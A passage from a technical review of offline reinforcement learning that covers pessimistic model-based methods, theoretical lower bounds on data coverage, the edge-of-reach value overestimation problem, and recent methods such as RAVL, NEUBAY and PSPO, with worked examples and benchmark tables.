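where V_max is the largest possible return. The model loss measures T's errors on recorded transitions, weighted by how often π would visit each state-action pair relative to its frequency in the data. If this ratio exceeds a threshold, the pair counts towards the uncovered share instead. The method picks the pair (π, T) with the highest result. Choosing the most favourable model sounds like the opposite of pessimism, but the expression is a lower bound on the true return for every model, apart from sampling error and errors in the value functions and estimated data distribution that it uses.

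The guarantee is still useful only if the best model is very accurate. One of its terms is 6V_max × ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is that model's average total variation error along the comparison policy's path. With γ = 0.9 and rewards up to 1, an ε of 0.001 allows a loss of 6, when the maximum possible value is 10.

In a test on D4RL, the method chose among policies that MOPO had trained in five different models. On Hopper's medium data, the chosen policies averaged a return of 809, compared with 175 for ordinary MOPO and 379 for the best version of a rival method that looks for one model to serve all policies. The rival did better on HalfCheetah's medium data, with 3,858 against 3,290. The standard deviations over five seeds were often more than half the average. The candidate policies were also weak, since the best average on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, 207, is a normalised score of about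 4. The test is therefore better evidence that the method avoids bad policies than that it finds good ones.

The class of value functions can cause similar trouble. Jiang and Xie recall a result from 1996 that repeatedly fitting a Q-function to its own Bellman targets can diverge, even with infinite data and a class that contains the true function. Suppose state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and there are no rewards, so both true values are 0. The class represents the two values as θ and 2θ, so θ = 0 gives the true values. If fitting starts from any other θ, the target for both states is 2γθ, and the best fit to equal amounts of data from both is θ′ = 1.2γθ. With γ = 0.9, the error grows by 8 per cent with each round of fitting.

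The usual remedy is to assume Bellman completeness, which means that the Bellman update of every function in the class is also in the class. In the example, this holds if the two values can vary independently. Adding functions to a class can break completeness, because the class must then contain their updates too.

### Data that miss the good policy

If the dataset doesn't cover a good policy, a pessimistic method can at best compete with the policies the dataset does cover. No algorithm can guarantee to match the best policy in this situation, as the junction example shows. The left turn is worth 10, and the dataset contains no right turns. Suppose the right turn is worth either 2 or 15. The dataset is the same in both cases, so any algorithm must turn right with the same probability p in both. It loses 8p on average if the right turn is worth 2 and 5(1 − p) if it is worth 15. The larger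 of the two losses is smallest at p = 5/13, where both are about 3.1, so every algorithm loses at least that much on average in one of the cases.

A pessimist who maximises the worst-case return sets p = 0 and risks losing 5, while someone who minimises the worst-case loss turns right 38 per cent of the time. Jiang and Xie note that these two goals agree in most of reinforcement learning but lead to different policies under pessimism, so the choice between them is a matter of preference.

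It might seem that careful planning of the data collection would solve the problem. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, show that it doesn't if the behaviour policy has to be fixed in advance, as a hospital might require. For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, they prove that the number of episodes needed to come within ε of the best return is, in the worst case, at least proportional to

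A^min(S − 1, H) / ε²

The bound applies to any algorithm, even with the best behaviour policy one can choose without knowing the environment. With two actions, 20 steps and at least 21 states, the first factor is 2²⁰, or about a million. Such a number arises, for example, when an agent must open 20 doors in a row, each with two keys to choose from, and a wrong key ends the episode. Random choices open all 20 doors about once in a million episodes.

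A collector who can adapt to earlier results needs far fewer episodes, only polynomially many in S, A and H. Offline learning remains feasible if the number of states or the horizon is small. But even with a nearly optimal behaviour policy, the number of episodes needed still grows exponentially in the worst case, and Xiao and colleagues don't expect pessimism to help much there.

A policy penalty doesn't guarantee coverage. Jiang and Xie call KL a very weak regulariser because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the learned and behaviour policies' action probabilities. If the learned policy takes an action 1 per cent of the time and the behaviour policy takes it once in a million times, the ratio is 10,000, but the action adds only 0.01 × log(10,000) ≈ 0.09 to the KL divergence.

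### Full coverage can still be too little

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove a more surprising lower bound in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that shares its main title with the 2020 tutorial. They construct environments with two actions and up to S states, for any S ≥ 9 and any γ between 1/2 and 1. The conditions look ideal:

- No policy visits any state-action pair, at any step, more than 16 times as often as it occurs in the data.
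- The learner has only two candidate value functions, and they include the true Q-function of every policy.

Yet any algorithm that uses fewer than a constant times S^(1/3) samples loses at least a constant fraction of the largest possible return in one of these environments. For a continuous state space, S can be as large as we like, so no fixed number of samples is enough in general.

The difficulty comes from data on states that no policy can reach. In a single environment these states are irrelevant, but the learner can't tell which states they are, and they create misleading correlations in the data. In practice, data come from policies that someone actually ran, which rules out unreachable states. A second theorem covers this case, with states that are merely rare at some steps. The number of samples must then be at least proportional to

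min{S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1 − γ))}

where C ≥ 64 limits the ratio that was at most 16 before. For C = 64 the middle term is only 4, so this theorem becomes restrictive only when coverage is much poorer. At C = 640 the term is about a million.

These results rule out guarantees that rely only on good coverage and a value class containing the truth. Bellman completeness restores a guarantee that doesn't depend on S, and so does a small class of dynamics models that contains the true one, as in Uehara and Sun's theorem. That theorem is compatible with the first construction only if log|M| for the construction's model class M grows at least as fast as S^(1/3).

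### Penalties that leave only imitation

Even when every assumption holds, a policy penalty that is far too strong makes the learned policy copy the recorded behaviour. Something similar happened in Qin and colleagues' HalfCheetah test, where the policy trained with a divergence penalty did no better than plain imitation.

Benchmarks can hide this failure. Xiao and colleagues observe that the field's promising results almost always come from datasets collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. On such data, staying close to the recorded behaviour is already a good strategy. They consider this way of collecting data unrealistic and argue that it steers research towards methods that exploit it, including pessimistic ones.

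An excessive uncertainty penalty favours whichever policy has the most predictable outcome, such as keeping a robot still, and this can be worse than imitation. Suppose two dynamics models fit the data. The behaviour policy would earn 10 under the first and 2 under the second, while standing still would earn 3 under both. A maximin learner stands still, because the worst case is 3 for standing still and 2 for the behaviour policy. If the first model is true, the learner earns 7 less than it would by imitating the behaviour policy.

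Jiang and Xie describe a variant that avoids this by maximising the worst-case improvement over a reference policy:

choose π to maximise min [J(π, P′) − J(π_ref, P′)], the minimum running over all P′ in the uncertainty set

With the behaviour policy as the reference, standing still has a worst-case improvement of 3 − 10 = −7, while keeping the behaviour policy has an improvement of 0 under every model. The chosen policy is therefore never worse than the reference, as long as the uncertainty set contains the true dynamics. If the set is so large that every other policy does worse than the behaviour policy under some model, the learner just imitates the behaviour policy.

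## Is model error what breaks these methods?

MOPO's theorem implies that a learner with a perfect dynamics model needs no penalty, because its return in the model equals its true return. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and changing nothing else. Because the model has no error, the penalties of MOPO and MOBILE both become zero, and the two methods become the same algorithm. The table gives normalised scores over six seeds. RAVL is the paper's own method and has no penalty on the dynamics.

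| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
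| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

With perfect dynamics, MOBILE's score fell below 20 on five of the nine datasets, and only two HalfCheetah scores stayed about the same. In a related test on Walker2d's medium-expert data, Sims and colleagues blended the learned model's predictions with the true ones. MOPO failed as the blend approached the true predictions, even though they retuned its penalty weight.

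The swap removes both the model error and the penalty. If model error were the only problem, removing both should do no harm, so the penalty must have been preventing some other failure.

### A target that nothing corrects

These methods start their rollouts from recorded states and typically stop after one to five steps. Suppose a robot starts every rollout at 0 metres, and at each step it either stays put or moves 1 metre forward. Every step earns a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, so every position is truly worth 10. Rollouts last two steps, and the furthest one is

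0 m → 1 m → 2 m

For the two forward moves, the Bellman updates are

Q(0 m) ← 1 + 0.9 × Q(1 m)

Q(1 m) ← 1 + 0.9 × Q(2 m)

No stored transition starts at 2 metres, because the robot only gets there as the rollout ends. The estimate at 2 metres therefore enters a target, but no update ever corrects it. Sims and colleagues call such a state edge-of-reach, meaning that some policy can reach it at the last step of a rollout and no policy can reach it sooner. (In a continuous or noisy environment, "no policy" becomes "almost never".)

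A neural network extrapolates from the positions it trains on, so a wrong estimate at 2 metres can change during training, whereas in a table of values it would stay fixed. Suppose the network's estimate at 2 metres is always 1.2 times its estimate at 1 metre, which starts at the correct value of 10.

| Rounds of updates | Estimate at 1 m | Estimate at 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 |
| 1 | 11.8 | 14.2 |
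| 10 | 36 | 43 |
| 50 | 1,043 | 1,251 |
| 100 | 49,482 | 59,378 |

The robot never received a reward above 1. If the network had extrapolated downwards, to 0.8 times the estimate at 1 metre, staying put would have looked better than moving on, and the estimate at 1 metre would have remained at 10. Maximisation discards the underestimate and keeps the overestimate, as it did with the untried right turn at the junction. Here, though, the robot never gets to try any action at 2 metres.

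An error at the end of a short rollout shrinks little as it passes back to the start. Sims and colleagues prove that an error of ε at the end of a k-step rollout adds γ^(k−t) × ε to the estimate at step t. For γ = 0.99 and k = 5, about 95 per cent of the error reaches the recorded state where the rollout began.

### Evidence for this explanation

The rival explanation is model exploitation. When Sims and colleagues trained without a penalty in a learned model on Walker2d's medium-expert data, the Q-values passed 10¹⁰. At γ = 0.99, a constant reward per step gives a Q-value 100 times that reward, so the policy would have needed rewards of about 10⁸ per step to justify those values. The rewards it sampled in the model averaged 3.96, the same as under the true dynamics. The model's rewards were slightly lower than the true ones on HalfCheetah (4.89 against 5.01) and Hopper (2.37 against 2.44).

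This rules out false rewards as the source of the explosion, but not false next states, which could also take the policy to states the critic wasn't trained on. However, the runs with true dynamics contain no false states either, and they also failed.

Sims and colleagues also built a toy environment in which each action is added to a point's position on a plane. Episodes last 30 steps, but rollouts last only 10 and always start inside a central square. The learner had the true dynamics. Its policy improved for about 25 epochs, then began to aim at places it had no data for, and collapsed once it reached the edge-of-reach states after about 160 epochs. By the end it ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary spot at the edge. Learning succeeded when the researchers inserted the correct values at only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 per cent of the states during training.

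### Pessimism about values instead of dynamics

RAVL (reach-aware value learning) trains an ensemble of critics, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates in the target:

r + γ min Qᵢ(s′, a′), with a′ from the learned policy and the minimum over all critics i

The critics tend to give similar values for states they have trained on and different values for states they haven't, so their minimum is low on unfamiliar states. An extra term keeps the critics from becoming too similar. Both ideas come from EDAC, a model-free method, but they have a different effect in RAVL. EDAC trains its critics on recorded actions but uses them to evaluate the policy's actions, so its minimum penalises unusual actions. RAVL trains mostly on rollouts, where the current policy has chosen all the actions, so its minimum mainly penalises unfamiliar states.

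With learned models, RAVL averages 77.3 on 12 D4RL datasets, between EDAC's 76.0 and MOBILE's 80.0. Its advantage is that it keeps working when the model improves. The comparison under true dynamics slightly favours RAVL, because Sims and colleagues retuned the weight on its diversity term for those runs. Retuning the weight on a model-error penalty would have had no effect, because that penalty is zero under true dynamics.

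They conclude that penalties on the dynamics had been preventing this overestimation by accident. In the corridor example, a penalty of more than 1.8 on the step from 1 to 2 metres would make the robot stay put in the first round, so the growth would never start. Uncertainty is usually higher far from the data, which is also where edge-of-reach states tend to lie. But the measured correlation between MOPO's penalty and the spread of RAVL's critics was modest, at 0.49 on Hopper, 0.43 on Walker2d and 0.27 on HalfCheetah.

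### How far the finding reaches

MOPO's lower bound still holds, since it is about full-length rollouts. But the theorem doesn't carry over to the program, because it describes the policy that maximises the penalised return, and an algorithm that cuts its rollouts short and fills in the rest with untrained values may never find that policy. Fan and Ramadge's analysis of short rollouts doesn't cover this problem either, because their smaller discount factor gives later states less weight but doesn't leave any of them untrained.

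Sims and colleagues overgeneralize when they say their result shows that every method with a dynamics penalty fails. They include MOReL, whose penalty does vanish under the true dynamics, but its rollouts can run to 500 steps. Count-MORL's penalty depends on how often a state-action pair occurs in the data, so it stays positive even if the model is exact. RAMBO trains its model as an adversary instead of using a penalty, and they didn't run it with the true dynamics. Model-free methods without rollouts have the older problem of untried actions. The recorded trajectories they train on usually run to the end of the episode, so nearly every next state is also the start of another transition.

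How much model error matters also depends on the benchmark. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that learned models of the D4RL robots are very accurate, which is why the edge-of-reach problem dominates there. On a benchmark where the policy sees only camera images, adding a penalty on the dynamics improved RAVL's performance.

Model exploitation does occur on other tasks. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) describes training policies for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, in a learned model with a MOPO-style penalty. Policies trained with a penalty weight of 0.5 or less earned high rewards in the model but failed badly outside it, while those trained with a weight of 1.0 did well in both. The D4RL runs did not show such high imagined rewards. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model*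 (2026) reproduced this set-up and again found that a larger weight narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated rewards.

Value overestimation and model error can affect the same task. In image-based control experiments in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a policy trained without an uncertainty penalty did nothing meaningful, mainly because of overestimated values. A policy trained with the penalty still failed often and had large model errors.

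### Long rollouts and a neutral average

If short rollouts cause the overestimation, longer ones might remove the need for a penalty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* introduced a method called NEUBAY (for "neutral Bayesian") that tries this. It keeps a belief over models (the posterior), as Guo and colleagues' method does, but chooses the policy with the highest average return:

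maximise E[J(π, m)], with the model m drawn from the posterior

MOPO subtracts a penalty from this average, and a maximin method replaces it with the minimum. NEUBAY keeps the average, but its policy has memory, so it can infer which model is right while it acts.

The paper illustrates this with two slot machines and a dataset that covers only the first, which pays out half the time. A policy with a large enough uncertainty penalty always plays the first machine. NEUBAY's policy tries the second for a while and then settles on the better one. Suppose the second machine is equally likely to pay out 90 or 10 per cent of the time, and ten tries are enough to tell which. Over 100 plays, NEUBAY's policy averages 90 wins if the second machine is good and 46 if it is bad, or 68 overall, while the penalized policy averages 50 in both cases. Trying the second machine works because a failed try uses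 up only one play. If the untried action is a right turn into a ditch and the episode ends there, the policy has no chance to use what it remembers.

For the simulated robots, the posterior is an ensemble of 100 equally weighted networks. Each rollout uses one network throughout, so that the dynamics stay consistent and the policy can use its memory to identify them. Rollouts start from any recorded state, together with the history that led to it. They end when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset, or when the episode would end. Many last between 64 and 512 steps. The networks use layer normalisation, which rescales their internal features at every step, to limit how far a predicted state can move and keep predictions from diverging over long rollouts.

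The case for long rollouts extends Sims and colleagues' proposition. Let δⱼ be the error left over from the j-th update, working backwards along a rollout of H steps, and ε the error at the state where it ends. The error at the start is then at most

a discounted sum of the δⱼ, plus γ^H × ε

For γ = 0.99, the factor γ^H is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. But the bound takes ε as given, so it does not show whether ε stays small. If the corridor in the example were 512 metres long, the estimate at the last position would still grow by about 8 per cent per round, provided the network kept extrapolating upwards from the position before it. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether long rollouts stop the runaway growth.

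### What the experiments support

The next table shows how a single change affected NEUBAY's average score. The robotic-hand and antmaze columns leave out tasks on which the method scored zero.

| Version | D4RL running robots (12 datasets) | NeoRL running robots (9) | Robotic hand (3) | Antmaze (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEUBAY | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| Rollouts end at the 90th percentile of disagreement | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |
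| Uncertainty penalty, weight 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| Uncertainty penalty, weight 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |
| No memory | 75.8 | 66.8 | 36.4 | 1.3 |

Rollout length matters most. When rollouts ended earlier, scores dropped to 5 or less on 16 datasets, and the Q-values were far too high. Memory matters much less on the running robots, and on NeoRL the version without memory did slightly better. Adapting during the episode, the main benefit in the slot-machine example, therefore explains little of the method's success on those tasks.

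The penalty rows are the most direct test of whether pessimism is needed, and on average the penalty didn't help. But the researchers had used real returns to tune two other settings for the version without a penalty, and they kept those settings when they added it. The penalty also helped a lot on some datasets. With the best weight, the score rose from 54.2 to 105.8 on Hopper's medium data and from 24.5 to 48.2 on Hopper's random data, though the best weight differed across datasets.

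NEUBAY is competitive with other methods but not the best on average. It scored 80.1 on D4RL's locomotion tasks, against the best rival's 83.6, and 64.7 on NeoRL, against 73.3. On the full set of antmaze tasks it scored 28.8, while the best model-based rival scored 64.9. It had the highest mean score on 7 of 33 datasets, including Walker2d's medium data (106.4, up from 95.5), but only three of the seven gains were statistically significant.

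NEUBAY's results partly fit the slot-machine example. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. The paper suggests that the ensemble may represent the posterior poorly when coverage is narrow. It recommends the method for low-quality or moderately broad data where the policy may adapt after deployment, and suggests restoring the penalty where safety is critical. Safety is often critical in applications involving patients, students and customers, which are the usual reasons for learning offline.

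NEUBAY also has its own safeguards. It ends rollouts where the networks disagree too much, and for most datasets the paper recommends giving real data at least half the weight in training, which it describes as a softened regulariser.

### A theorem in favour of neutrality

The paper also compares the two principles mathematically. Let π_N be the policy with the best average return over the posterior and π_R the policy with the best worst-case return over a set M of models. The comparison uses a coverage ratio C(π) like Uehara and Sun's. To compute it, divide each model's squared error where π goes by its squared error on the data, then take the largest result. A second ratio, C̄(π), averages the numerator and the denominator over the posterior before dividing, so it can't exceed the largest ratio among the models in the posterior. A single model that fits the data perfectly but is wrong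 elsewhere can make C(π) infinite while C̄(π) stays finite.

For γ > 1/2, the theorem states that there is an environment and a dataset of n transitions for which, with some positive probability δ,

J(π_N) − J(π_R) > 8r_max/(1 − γ)² × √(ln(|M|/δ)/n) × (√C(π_R) − √C̄)

where C̄ is the larger of C̄(π_N) and C̄(π*), and π* is the optimal policy. This is an existence result, so it doesn't show that neutrality wins in general. The right-hand side is also positive only if the pessimistic policy has poor coverage, which is odd, because pessimism favours well-covered behaviour.

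The proof's own example has two slot machines and two candidate models that disagree only about the second machine. The worst-case policy always plays the first machine, where both models are right, so C(π_R) is 0, whereas the proof uses a value of at least 1. The bound is then at most zero and guarantees no advantage. The informal argument still holds, because a policy that never tries the second machine loses out whenever that machine is better.

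### Replies and follow-ups in 2026

Long rollouts can be combined with an uncertainty penalty, as in ADM-v2, a concurrent method that the NEUBAY paper discusses. ADM-v2 runs the model for entire episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Its long rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong, and very long ones could hurt when the penalty was weak.

Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, also start from a distribution over models but deliberately weight it towards bad outcomes. At each state-action pair, their method, PhyB, takes the k models that predict the lowest next-state values q and weights them in proportion to exp(−q/λ). If two models predict 2 and 10 and λ = 8, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the method uses 4.2 instead of the average, 6. If the true dynamics are certain to be in the ensemble, their theorem allows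 the estimated return to exceed the true one by up to λγ log k/(1 − γ), which is about 16 for λ = 0.1, k = 5 and γ = 0.99. This is a weaker guarantee than the strict lower bound they describe for this case. PhyB outperformed earlier methods on D4RL with fixed settings.

*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops the uncertainty penalty. Its method, PSPO, gives more weight to models whose predictions agree with the current critic. This is risky if the critic is wrong, because models that reproduce the critic's error then gain influence. On 18 D4RL datasets, PSPO averaged 91.2, compared with 88.2 for Guo and colleagues' pessimistic belief over models. The researchers call PSPO pessimism-free, and it does overestimate returns.

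But PSPO also subtracts a policy penalty, α × KL(π‖π_b), at every step. Without it, scores fell on all 18 datasets, by 5 to 79 per cent.
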